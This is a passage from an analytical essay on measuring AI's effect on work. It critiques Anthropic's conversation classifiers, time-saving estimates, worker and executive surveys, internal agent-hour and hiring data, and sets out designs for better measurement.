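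The new classifier also lets researchers compare the same output across products. A blog post takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. If a firm moved its writers from chat to Claude Code, its records would probably show a shift from augmentation to automation, even if the same people kept publishing the same number of posts.

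Other providers sort conversations differently, so nobody can directly compare their shares with Anthropic's. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, classed 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as "doing" (requests for a finished output), and 11% as expressing something. At Microsoft, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations and labelled the user's goal separately from the AI's action. When someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user is operating office equipment and the AI is training someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the activities in the user's goal and the AI's action didn't overlap at all. A single task label, as in the Index, can't capture this difference, which matters because an AI that explains a task is replacing a trainer, if anyone, rather than the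 person doing the task.

### Guessing how long a person would have taken

To get from conversations to hours, a provider has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) did this for 100,000 Claude.ai conversations and concluded that Claude cuts the time for a task by about 80%. Claude answered two questions about each transcript. The first was how many hours a competent professional with the right knowledge, context and tools would need for the work Claude had done. The second was how many minutes the user had spent, counting time to type, read, think and review. The saving is then:

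time saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

The average task would have taken 1.4 hours (84 minutes) without AI. With an 80% saving, it takes about 17 minutes. At the extreme, users took 11 minutes to develop teaching curricula that Claude estimated would otherwise take 4.5 hours, a saving of 96%.

Both times are guesses, and Anthropic tested the first. It asked Claude reworded versions of the question about 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, so Claude's estimates are consistent, though not necessarily accurate. Anthropic then gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. Claude tended to guess too high for short tasks, too low for long ones and somewhat too high overall.

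A rank correlation shows whether Claude puts tasks in roughly the right order. It would be the same if every estimate of the time a task takes by hand were twice the true time. In that case, the average task would take 42 minutes by hand instead of 84, and finishing it in 17 would save 60% rather than 80%. Neither test covered the second estimate, the time people spend with Claude. The comparison with recorded hours covered only software.

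The second guess doesn't reflect how long people actually spend checking Claude's work. Claude is asked to include time spent applying its suggestions outside the conversation, but it has only the transcript. If someone spends 17 minutes in the chat and another 25 comparing the figures with the source documents, the task takes 42 minutes and the true saving is 50%. The transcript is the same whether they check for 25 minutes or not at all. Work that continues in a new conversation the next day causes a similar error. Anthropic acknowledges these gaps and notes that controlled experiments have typically found smaller savings, from 56% down to less than zero.

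A log of when people type is better evidence than a guess. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of the organisation's own technical staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted a ten-minute window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. A model still had to guess the time without AI, with instructions to leave out failed work and anything that existed only because of the agents. The results ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person. (An 80% saving is the same as five times faster.)

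METR considers these figures a soft upper bound. The model's time estimates were usually longer than the staff's, and in a sample of eight code changes by one person, 47% of the estimated time was for work that person wouldn't have done without AI. Half an hour spent reading code without typing also adds nothing to the measured time. Even an accurate speedup factor would apply only to the work done with the agent. For example, a researcher who codes four times faster for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall.

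Scaling such estimates up to the whole economy makes them more fragile. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that if the whole United States adopted the AI of the time over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. The January report reproduced the 1.8 figure by including only tasks with at least 200 observations in its million conversations. Anthropic chose that cut-off because it matched the earlier result, and says a cut-off of 15 would have given roughly 5 points. Multiplying each task's saving by its success rate lowers the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 on chat data and 1.0 on API data.

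### From automated conversations to replaced workers

The API's 75% automation share overstates how often Claude did a person's job. Of 1,000 API records, about 750 are automated. If work use and success are as common among these as in the API sample overall, 555 are for work and 272 of those succeed. Some of the 272 are tasks that nobody would have done otherwise. The proportion across all firms is unknown, but if it matches the 27% that Anthropic's own staff reported, about 200 remain. This isn't an estimate of replaced work, because it counts requests rather than tasks, someone may have had to check each answer, and it leaves out the hours that augmented use saves.

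The records don't show who did the task before. In the June report, managers made up 23% of survey respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, so managers probably use Claude largely for other occupations' work. Suppose a manager has Claude analyse last quarter's sales. This may have replaced an afternoon of an analyst's work or saved the manager an evening, or the firm may otherwise have gone without the analysis. The conversation looks the same in each case, and the Index assigns it to whichever occupation O*NET associates with analysing sales.

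Usage records also omit employers' output. If a firm's automated requests double, the firm may have moved work from staff to agents, won twice as many customers, or installed software that retries every failed request. Firms can also inflate their token use deliberately. The records don't show jobs that a firm decided not to advertise, so Anthropic had to interview companies to learn that many were hiring less.

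The AI use most likely to replace people can also be the hardest to study. The research on 400,000 Claude Code sessions, for example, excluded sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. Its data also couldn't show whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

Even perfect records from one provider would cover only part of a firm's AI use. The imaginary support department's agent closes 30,000 tickets a month. If its software starts sending the simplest 20,000 to a cheaper model from another company, the first provider sees the department's automated use fall by two-thirds, while the second sees a new customer with 20,000 automated tickets. Neither can tell that the department's staff are doing the same work as the month before. Firms that run openly available models on their own machines may leave no record with any provider.

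### What providers could add

Results broken down by firm would help most. A provider already knows which account pays for each API request, so it could give every business customer a monthly count of completed tasks. It would need an identifier to link requests for the same task, and a marker for whether a person or a program started the task. If the customer's software also reported whether someone accepted, edited or rejected the result, the count could separate checked work from unchecked work. For the support department, this would replace a general automation share with the number of tickets the agent closed on its own.

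Publishing such figures is harder than giving them to the firm concerned. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company's data releases must not let anyone link an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity. A provider could instead publish totals by industry and firm size, with a minimum number of firms in each group. The minimum would have to be high, because if a group contains four support contractors and three publish their own figures, anyone can find the fourth's by subtraction.

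Outside researchers could check the classifications, and Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. In a 2026 pilot, it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR write their own questions for about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers could publish unwelcome findings, but they received only totals, and the data excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's early results suggest that Claude's time estimates correlate with the actual times from an earlier study of developers.

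The pilot also showed that the labels can easily be wrong. Claude will answer almost any question about a conversation, even when nothing in the conversation supports an answer, unless the question allows for "not applicable". The outside groups tested their questions on public chats, which they could read, but Anthropic found that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions from the results because it suspected the wording was at fault.

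If several providers asked the same well-tested questions, a firm could add up its use across all of them. It would still need its own records of output and staff time, which providers don't normally have. Anthropic is an exception because it is both provider and employer, so Wilmers and colleagues could follow individual employees and see their output rise as they adopted new AI tools.

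## Asking workers and managers what AI has taken over

Usage records don't show who did a task before AI did it, or whether the firm would have hired someone to do it. Workers and managers often know, so researchers ask them. The answers depend heavily on the wording, because people can use AI without saving time, and a firm can hand tasks to AI without dismissing anyone. Suppose that the 100 people in the imaginary support department take turns checking the agent's work. They and their manager could truthfully answer as follows:

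| Question | Answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Do you use AI at work? | All 100 say yes | Use |
| Does AI save you time? | Many say no, since they still work 160 hours a month | Time saved, as workers feel it |
| Does AI now do tasks your team used to do? | All 100 say yes | Tasks handed over |
| Has AI reduced your headcount? | The manager says no | Jobs cut |
| How many more people would you employ without AI? | The manager says ten | Hires not made |

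### Tasks that once went to a colleague

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. Epoch and the polling company Ipsos asked them about ten tasks common in office work, such as analysing data and maintaining records. For each task, they asked whether respondents use AI, how much of the task the AI does, whether the task takes less time than before and how much respondents edit the result. They also asked whether AI now does most or all of any task that respondents or their teams used to delegate to a coworker or contractor.

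One in five respondents named at least one such task. They named data analysis most often (7.1%), ahead of reading documents for work (5.7%) and record-keeping (5.3%). Ipsos (2026) gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points for the whole sample. For percentages this small, the margin is nearer 1.5 points, so the order of the three tasks is uncertain.

The 20% is a share of workers, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. If each of these people used to hand over two hours of work a week, AI has taken over 0.4 hours per worker across the whole sample, or 1% of a 40-hour week. The words "or their team" also allow double counting, since five colleagues can all report the same contractor. On the other hand, the question leaves out tasks that respondents used to do themselves, which made up most of what the agent took over in the support department.

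Another survey result suggests that people read the question loosely. Among respondents who design software, 10% say AI does most or all of that task. For each of the other nine tasks, the share among those who do it is below 7%. Yet 7.1% of all respondents, including those who never analyse data, say AI now does most or all of some data analysis that they or their team once delegated. Both can be true if respondents were thinking of one piece of the analysis, such as a monthly chart, or of work that a teammate had handed over. Either way, a "yes" could refer to a small amount of work.

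AI mostly assists with part of a task. Workers say the task takes less time in 37% of these cases, compared with 53% of cases where AI does most or all of it. Either way, about one in six tasks takes longer than before. Epoch points out that this doesn't prove AI slowed anyone down, because people may be doing more of the task or doing it better. Asking how long each report takes, for example, rather than how much time workers spend on reports, would have separated these explanations.

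Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, but this figure doesn't measure how long they spent checking them. A draft counts as unchanged even if someone spent half an hour checking it against its sources and found no mistakes.

In March, Epoch AI asked a different question of employed people who had used AI in the past week and used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. In *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), 27% of this group said AI had replaced some of their existing tasks, and 21% said they had started doing new tasks because of it. Half of all adults had used AI that week, and about half of the employed users used it at least as much for work. If employed people are about as likely to use AI as other adults, the 27% corresponds to roughly 7% of all workers (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.27). The difference between the 27% and July's 20% doesn't show that replacement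 declined, because the two surveys asked different people about different things.

Surveys about time saved have a similar problem. According to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026), the Society for Human Resource Management surveyed 5,875 US workers in March and April. Those who used AI reported saving about six hours a week and spending about four hours correcting its output. Their net saving is about six hours if they had already subtracted the correction time, and about two if they hadn't. Since 41% of workers used AI for work, the average saving across all workers is about 2.5 or 0.8 hours a week.

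### What finance chiefs report

Managers can see changes across a firm that a single employee can't. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. The separate answers give a second estimate of productivity growth:

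implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and cut its employment by 0.5%, the implied productivity growth is 1.5%. For 2025, the executives reported average productivity growth of 1.8% when asked directly, but their answers on revenue and employment implied 0.6%. For 2026, they expected 3.0% when asked directly, and their other answers implied 1.8%. The executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers converted to midpoints. The gap remains if the researchers use the top or bottom of each range instead.

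Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects better quality and improvements that haven't yet raised revenue. They note that the growth executives reported for 2025 is about equal to the growth implied for 2026, which would fit a one-year delay in revenue. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. If they are too optimistic about AI, both numbers would be too high, and the match would be weak evidence of a delay.

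The survey also asked which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance. Half of the firms wrote that AI would replace none, 6% were unsure and 44% described some replacement. Research assistants sorted the answers by occupation, and the researchers calculated an index for each group:

negative exposure index = mentions of replacement ÷ mentions of enhancement

| Occupation group | Index |
|---|---|
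| Office and administrative support | 2.03 |
| Business and financial | 0.83 |
| Computer and information technology | 0.60 |
| Legal | 0.47 |
| Management | 0.14 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.10 |

For office and administrative support, executives mentioned replacement about twice as often as enhancement. When a firm mentioned both for the same occupation, the researchers counted only the replacement, which raises the index. Suppose four firms say AI replaces bookkeepers, four say it enhances them and two say both. The index is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5, but it would be 6 ÷ 6, or 1.0, if the researchers counted the last two firms on both sides. The index also gives a firm that replaces one clerk in 500 the same weight as a firm that replaces all of them. The ranking of occupations is therefore more useful than the index values.

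Replacing roles had very little effect on total employment. Firms that described some replacement estimated that AI reduced their headcount by 0.14% in 2025 and expected a reduction of 0.55% in 2026. The other firms reported small gains. Weighted to represent the US economy, the forecasts for 2026 add up to a loss of about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78,000 to 925,000.

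Managers can interpret even a direct question about employment in different ways. The support department's manager could report that AI changed employment by 0%, because the department still has 100 people, or by −9%, because it would have had 110 without AI. If many executives compare this year's headcount with last year's, the survey misses hires that firms decided not to make.

### Jobs that firms never advertised

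Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies help fill this gap because an interviewer can ask what a company had planned. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI. Neely reports that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise need, and about a third came from companies leaving jobs empty after people resigned. An unfilled vacancy is firmer evidence because someone had been doing the job, whereas the evidence from growth without hiring depends on a manager's guess about how many people the growth would have required. One company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. An employee survey would probably miss that, because the executives may not think they have taken over an analyst's work and the analysts the company might have hired don't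 work there.

Questions about layoffs have the same blind spot. Fortune (2026) reports that few people said yes when a YouGov survey asked, "Since 2023, have you lost a job due to AI". But YouGov surveyed employed adults, so the sample excluded anyone who had lost a job and not found another. Those who had found another might not know whether AI was the reason they lost the previous one, because employers don't always explain a dismissal and may have several reasons for it.

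### Work that nobody would have done without AI

In a staff survey that Anthropic (2025) published in December, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 59% of their work. They put new work at 27% of that Claude-assisted work, or about 16% of everything they did. The share of new work is the figure that other methods most often lack. Respondents also reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task while producing considerably more, so a survey of hours saved alone would have missed most of the change.

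New work can make up a very different share elsewhere than Anthropic's 27%. In the support department, 16,000 of the agent's 30,000 tickets, or 53%, exist only because replies are quick. Applying the 27% there would give an estimate of 21,900 tickets' worth of human work replaced, instead of 14,000.

Anthropic's staff are also unusual respondents. Of the 132, 68 answered posts in internal chat channels and 64 answered direct messages, which the researchers sent to 207 people. Keen users may have been more likely to reply, and respondents gave their names to an employer that sells the product. Some questions were also ambiguous. More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, but some may have meant work that needs no checking and others work that needs only a quick look.

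### Memory, guesswork and interests

Most of these surveys ask people to remember how they worked before AI. Anthropic asked its staff to compare their current productivity with twelve months earlier, and they put the gain from Claude at 50% now and 20% then. Memory is a weak basis for such a comparison, and METR found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. A large gain is more believable because the code changes each engineer completed per day rose by 67% when Anthropic adopted its programming agent. However, we can't tell from this count whether people would have made those changes without AI.

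Even someone with a perfect memory can only guess what would have happened without AI. People who have stopped doing a task may no longer know how long it takes, and few have any reason to think about which dashboards they wouldn't have had without AI. Managers who wrote a hiring plan before their firm adopted AI have a better starting point, although sales or interest rates may also have changed the plan.

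Workers and managers also have reasons to distort their answers. Huxiu describes an executive who found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they saved walking their dogs. Their caution is understandable, since among the uses with a clear benefit in Anthropic's interviews, 55% raised the company's output and only 7% directly benefited employees. An employer's own survey is therefore likely to understate the time saved. Executives speaking to investors have an incentive to overstate it. Neely quotes the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow telling investors that efficiency gains mean "we're able to not hire as many people". *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interviews were anonymous, which leaves less reason to exaggerate, but that Anthropic chose the companies for variety rather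 than to represent American firms.

Surveys of AI users have a further bias, because people who found AI useless have mostly stopped using it. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026), most users in Anthropic's June 2026 report said AI had made them more productive. Users also thought AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests. This can be consistent with the usage records, which show what people ask Claude to do, because users were judging what AI could do. Active users may also know of more uses for AI than colleagues who have hardly tried it.

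Survey results can change a lot depending on who is asked. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people about tasks that AI is well suited to. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff may have better tools and more suitable work, or they may be more enthusiastic. Either way, their answers are a poor guide to other firms.

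Some measures also combine replacement that has already happened with replacement that people expect. In another of its user surveys, Anthropic grouped people who said AI was already replacing their role with those who thought it soon would. The combined share rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points of observed exposure. This shows that people in more exposed occupations worry more, but it doesn't show how many of them have lost work.

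### What a good question would contain

A useful question names a task that the respondent does. Bick and colleagues ask workers for their occupation and then about that occupation's ten most important tasks, whereas Epoch asked everyone about the same ten tasks. Using the same list makes answers easier to compare across occupations, but it misses work that isn't on the list.

The question also has to define AI. The October 2026 survey in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) defined an "AI service" as a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Under that definition, someone in the support department who only checks the agent's tickets would not count as an AI user. Epoch also changed "past week" to "past 7 days" and warned that changes in wording may affect answers. A firm that wants to follow a trend should therefore keep its questions the same or, when it changes them, give the old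 wording to a random half of its staff and the new wording to the other half.

For each task, a worker could then answer four questions about the last seven days:

1. How many times did AI do all or part of this task, including AI built into your employer's software?
2. How long would the AI's part have taken a person each time?
3. How long did people spend instructing the AI, checking its work and correcting it?
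4. Without AI, how many of these would you, a colleague or a contractor have done, and how many would nobody have done?

Suppose an analyst used AI to write ten summaries last week. Each took her 15 minutes with AI and would have taken an hour without it. If she would have written all ten anyway, AI saved her 7.5 hours (10 × 1 − 10 × 0.25). If she would have written only four, it saved her 1.5 hours (4 × 1 − 10 × 0.25). Most surveys never ask how much of the work people would have done without AI, though in this example the answer changes the estimated savings by a factor of five.

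Managers need different questions: how many people they had planned to employ by now, how many they do employ, which vacancies they left empty, how many contractor hours they cut, and how much of each change they would have made without AI. Asking for the written staffing plan makes the answers depend less on memory. Asking workers and their manager about the same task would also help, because the workers know how long it takes to check the AI's output and the manager knows whether the firm had planned to hire anyone.

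## Combining agent logs with a firm's own records

Workers and managers have to guess at much of what AI has changed, but a firm already records some of it. Its software logs when agents ran and who started them, and other systems record what staff produced, whom the firm hired and how many hours people spent in meetings. By joining these records, a firm can check whether the same person produced more after starting to use agents and whether its hiring changed. The most detailed published example is Wilmers and colleagues' October 2026 study of their own company, Anthropic.

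### Linking the records

The records need something in common to link them, usually an employee number and a month.

| Records | What they supply | Linked by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | Who started each session, how long it ran and how long it waited | Employee and month |
| Output systems | Tickets closed, contracts completed, code changed | Employee and month, ideally also session |
| Personnel files | Role, level, start date | Employee |
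| Hiring records | Vacancies, hires at each level, interview notes | Team and month |
| Calendars | Hours in meetings | Employee and month |

According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, Anthropic used all five kinds, along with staff surveys, internal messages and 17 interviews. Linking output to individual sessions is the most useful step. Without it, a firm may know that someone ran more agents and closed more tickets in May, but not whether the agents worked on those tickets.

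Some sessions have no employee to link to. In the imaginary support department, a customer starts each session by writing in, so the firm has to link it to a ticket and a team instead.

### What an agent hour measures

An agent hour is one hour of one agent session, so three agents working side by side for an hour log three agent hours (爱范儿, *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗*, 2026). By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were logging six agent hours for every hour employees worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Dominguez's *The Agent Workforce Kit* (2026).

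A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives the fullest definition. Agent hours cover interactive sessions that employees started, plus any helper agents those sessions launched. They include the time a model spends generating text and using tools, and exclude waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are headcount times 40 hours a week. If staff work 50 hours, the ratio of agent hours to employee hours falls from 6 to 4.8.

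Agents spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, so it matters a great deal whether the measure counts shorter waits. It probably does, since it wouldn't need a 30-minute limit if it left out all waiting. However, neither the Korean summary nor Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which also describes the method, says so explicitly. Agents would have been active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour (6 × 0.2) if 80% of the counted hours were waiting, and for the full 6 if none were. The actual figure could be in between, because the 80% may include long waits that the ratio leaves out.

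The two ways of counting can give very different results, as in the support department. Suppose the agent handles each of its 30,000 tickets in one session, which stays open for 20 minutes. The agent is active for only 4 of those minutes and waits for the customer during the other 16.

| What counts | Calculation | Agent hours | Per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time open | 30,000 × 20 ÷ 60 | 10,000 | 0.63 |
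| Time active | 30,000 × 4 ÷ 60 | 2,000 | 0.13 |

People worked 16,000 hours that month. Neither the agent's active time nor its open time equals the 6,000 human-equivalent hours, which depend on how long people would have needed to handle the tickets. If a new model works twice as fast, active time falls to 1,000 hours even though the agent closes the same number of tickets. If customers take ten minutes longer to reply, open time rises to 15,000 hours. If the firm used Anthropic's definition of interactive sessions, it would report no agent hours, because no employee starts these sessions.

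Press accounts also disagree about when agents' hours first exceeded employees' hours at Anthropic. Dominguez and 腾讯科技 date this to March 2026, counting both the sessions employees direct and those that run autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which retells a Guardian article, gives May and doesn't specify which sessions are counted. The sessions employees direct could have passed employees' hours on their own in May, but March is the better-supported date for all agents together.

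The March date and the August ratio therefore come from different measures. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts them in one sentence, which makes it look as if one ratio rose from one to six in five months. The August figure leaves out autonomous sessions, so the ratio for all agents must have been higher than six by then.

Even an exact count of hours may not matter much to a firm. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important. A firm pays its employees while they wait, but an agent waiting for an answer costs very little, so a firm could cut its agents' waiting time without gaining anything.

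### Choosing what to count as output

Researchers need to compare hours of agent activity with something the firm produces. Wilmers and colleagues counted a different output for each role and expressed the count relative to December 2025. The table lists the increases that Dominguez reports, and the last column gives a reason other than better work that each count could rise. A commit is a set of changes that an engineer saves to the firm's code.

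| Role | Output per person | Level (December 2025 = 1) | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Commits | 5.1 | Splitting the same change into smaller commits |
| Data scientists | Database queries | 3.1 | Agents running queries whose results nobody uses |
| Legal staff | Contracts | 3.1 | More customers accepting standard terms |
| Salespeople | Deals | 1.7 | A better product to sell |
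| Recruiters | Hires | 1.4 | More vacancies to fill |

Dominguez trusts the commit figure least. According to Token Runner, the study includes the caution that "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact". Contracts and deals are somewhat more reliable measures because someone outside the firm has to agree to them, although Anthropic's sales were growing fast anyway.

Counts per person can also fall when agents take the easy work, even if people are no less productive. After the support department got an agent, its 100 people handled more hard tickets than before and also checked the agent's answers. They closed 30,000 tickets a month, down from 40,000, so the count per person fell 25%, from 400 to 300. The department should count easy and hard tickets separately, leave out tickets that customers reopen, and record whether a person or the agent closed each one.

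### Following the same person over time

Anthropic tripled in size in a year and its revenue grew rapidly, so output per person might have risen without agents. To separate the two, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. They dated adoption to the first month in which an engineer used at least five agent sessions, and estimated what economists call a two-way fixed effects model:

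output of a person in a month = person effect + month effect + adoption effect + everything else

The person effect removes lasting differences between engineers, such as one always writing more code than her colleagues. The month effect removes changes that affect everyone, such as a product launch. Suppose adopters go from 20 commits a month to 50 while the others go from 10 to 16. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the effect of agents is 30 extra commits. If adopters, like the others, would have gained 6 commits without agents, the effect is only 24, and they produce 50 commits instead of 26, or 92% more. If their commits would instead have grown by the same 60% as the others', they would have reached 32, and the gain is 56%. Researchers therefore have to state whether they compare absolute or percentage changes.

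Engineers' code output at Anthropic rose significantly after adoption, but neither 腾讯科技 nor Dominguez says by how much. The 5.1-fold rise in commits can't be attributed to adoption alone, because it includes the effects of everything else that changed after December.

Token Runner also quotes the study's warning that "tool adoption is not random". An engineer may start using agents because she has just been given a project with a lot of routine code, in which case her output would have risen anyway. The five-session rule could make this problem worse, because an engineer is more likely to reach five sessions in a busy month, so the adoption date will tend to fall when output is high for other reasons. A chart of output in the months before and after adoption would help. If output was already rising before adoption, or fell back soon after, the workload is a likely explanation.

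Agents may also affect the output of engineers who don't have them, which would bias the comparison. If these engineers spend more time reviewing their colleagues' agent-written code, they write less of their own, and the gap between the groups exaggerates the gain. The gap understates the gain if they work faster because of tools that agents helped to build. When engineers adopt agents at different times, the model also partly compares late adopters with earlier ones. If the early adopters are still getting better at using agents, some of their progress can be counted as a change that affected everyone, which makes the estimated effect too small. It is safer to compare new adopters only with people who have not yet adopted. Assigning agents at random would deal with the timing problem, but not with the effects on colleagues.

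For an agent that no employee adopts, a firm can compare teams instead. Suppose a second support department has no agent, and its staff hours rise by 10% over the same period. If the first department would have grown equally fast, it would have needed 17,600 hours instead of the 16,000 it worked, so the agent displaced 1,600 hours. The 16,000 hours include checking time, so the comparison already accounts for it. The comparison fails if the second department grew for a reason that didn't affect the first, such as a new product that only the second department's customers use.

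### Checking whether the code lasts

Output can rise because people accept worse work. To test for this, Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that people wrote by hand, and checked how much of each the company deleted or reverted to its earlier version within 90 days. They compared only code from the same person, month and folder. Otherwise, agents might look worse just because people use them for experiments, or better because people give them the easy parts of the codebase.

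*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports no statistically significant difference. It also checks several other signs of poor quality, including deletions made to fix bugs, comments that switch off automatic warnings, notes marking unfinished work, and tests that pass or fail unpredictably.

The same deletion rate can still mean more repair work. If an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a month and now produces 5,000 with agents, a 10% deletion rate means that someone has to remove 500 lines instead of 100. 4,500 of her lines survive instead of 900, but the firm also has five times as much new code to maintain.

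Survival is also only a rough guide to quality. Engineers delete good code when a product changes, and they may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it. Some faults take longer than 90 days to appear. A small sample could also hide a real gap between the two kinds of code, so a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't prove that they are equally good. A firm should publish the range of differences that its data allow. If the deletion rate for agent code could be anywhere from two points lower to eight points higher, the test is much weaker than if the range is one point either way.

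The same test would work outside software. A support department could compare how often the agent's answers and people's answers to similar questions from the same month lead to a second ticket within 30 days. A legal team could count contracts that need correcting after signature.

### How long people spend managing agents

The time employees spend managing agents offsets some of the work the agents save. Anthropic's employees do a growing amount of what the study calls meta-work, such as writing instructions for agents, having one agent review another and building tools to monitor them. Managing agents accounts for about 22% of interactive Claude sessions, up from 10% in autumn 2025, according to the fuller accounts by Dominguez, 腾讯科技 and Quiroz-Gutierrez. Bot Mutiny mistakenly reports the 22% as a share of employees' time.

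A task's share of sessions can be very different from its share of working time. Suppose an employee runs 50 sessions a week, of which 11 (22%) are about managing agents. If each takes ten minutes of her attention, together they take less than two hours, or about 5% of a 40-hour week. If each takes an hour, they take 28%. The share of sessions also depends on how well one line describes a session, because it comes from an automatic classifier that sorted 2,000 one-line summaries of chats.

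Meta-work also leaves out some of the most important human time. If someone asks Claude for a report and spends an hour checking it, the session counts as ordinary work. A firm that subtracted only meta-work from the hours its agents saved would therefore not subtract that hour. In the support department, it would leave out the 1,200 hours of checking.

Wilmers and colleagues approached the burden of checking from another direction, by estimating how long it would take to read everything the agents write:

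reading hours = output tokens × 0.75 words per token ÷ 250 words per minute ÷ 60

According to Hochstein, reading the agent output for one person's week would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer reading for 40 hours a week could get through about 9% of it. Much of this text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to see, so these figures don't measure how long people spend reading, or how long they should. But they do show that engineers can't be reading everything, and a firm that reports very little checking time should also say how much of the output people checked.

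Calendars can show some of the time that agent logs miss. The median employee at Anthropic spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and the increase is 16% among technical staff who don't manage people. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the overall increase to the company's growth, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the use of agents.

### What the hiring records show

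Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. In non-technical departments, juniors still made up about a quarter of hires. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's managers, about one in three in machine learning and about one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to cut back on hiring.

These figures are shares, and the company was growing quickly. Token Runner notes that the number of technical hires was still increasing. If a firm goes from 100 technical hires to 300 while the junior share falls from 27% to 9%, it hires 27 juniors both times. The technical share of Anthropic's staff also fell, from 61% to 56%. If that fall and the tripling happened over roughly the same period as the change in the junior share, junior technical staff rose from about 13 to 24 for every 100 employees at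 the start. If the technical and junior shares had stayed the same, the number would have risen to 38.

The difference between 24 and 38 isn't an estimate of how many junior jobs agents replaced. A rapidly expanding firm might want experienced people for other reasons, and it can promote juniors without filling their old positions. The stable share in non-technical departments makes a company-wide change in hiring policy a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out changes specific to technical work, such as harder problems that need specialists. To better estimate how many jobs agents replaced, Anthropic could compare junior hires with the staffing plans its teams wrote before they adopted agents.

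### A company studying itself

Anthropic sells the product it studied and was preparing to list its shares when the study came out. According to Bot Mutiny, Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, objected that the study takes the perspective of a company looking for investors and that no outside auditor assessed it. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* points out that Anthropic published charts and totals but no raw data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

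This objection applies least to personnel records, which leave fairly little room for interpretation, though a firm can still choose which levels count as junior. It applies most to agent hours, because the way waiting is counted could by itself change the ratio by a factor of five. The comparison of engineers falls in between, since its result depends on the definition of adoption and on which engineers the researchers included.

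Other firms may get different results even if every figure is right. Anthropic's staff know its models unusually well, and they may use agents for work that a customer would consider too expensive, because the company does not pay a supplier's price to run them. Much of the company's work is also programming, which agents do well and where software already records the output. An insurer or a hospital would need to choose its own output measures and collect several months of records before introducing agents, because it could not reconstruct most of those records later.

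An outside auditor could check the main results without access to employees' conversations. The auditor could recalculate the six-to-one ratio, with and without waiting, from the start and end times of sessions and a record of when each agent was active. With each engineer's monthly output, labeled by code number instead of name, the auditor could also change the adoption threshold from five sessions to two or ten and check whether the gain remains.

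## Running experiments inside firms

Anthropic's engineers chose when to start using agents, so nobody can be sure how much of their extra output the agents caused. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning AI access at random. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, and the group without AI shows how the other group would have done without it.

Researchers can't observe the same person with and without AI at once, but they can estimate the average difference that AI makes, called the average treatment effect:

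average treatment effect ≈ average outcome of those with AI − average outcome of those without

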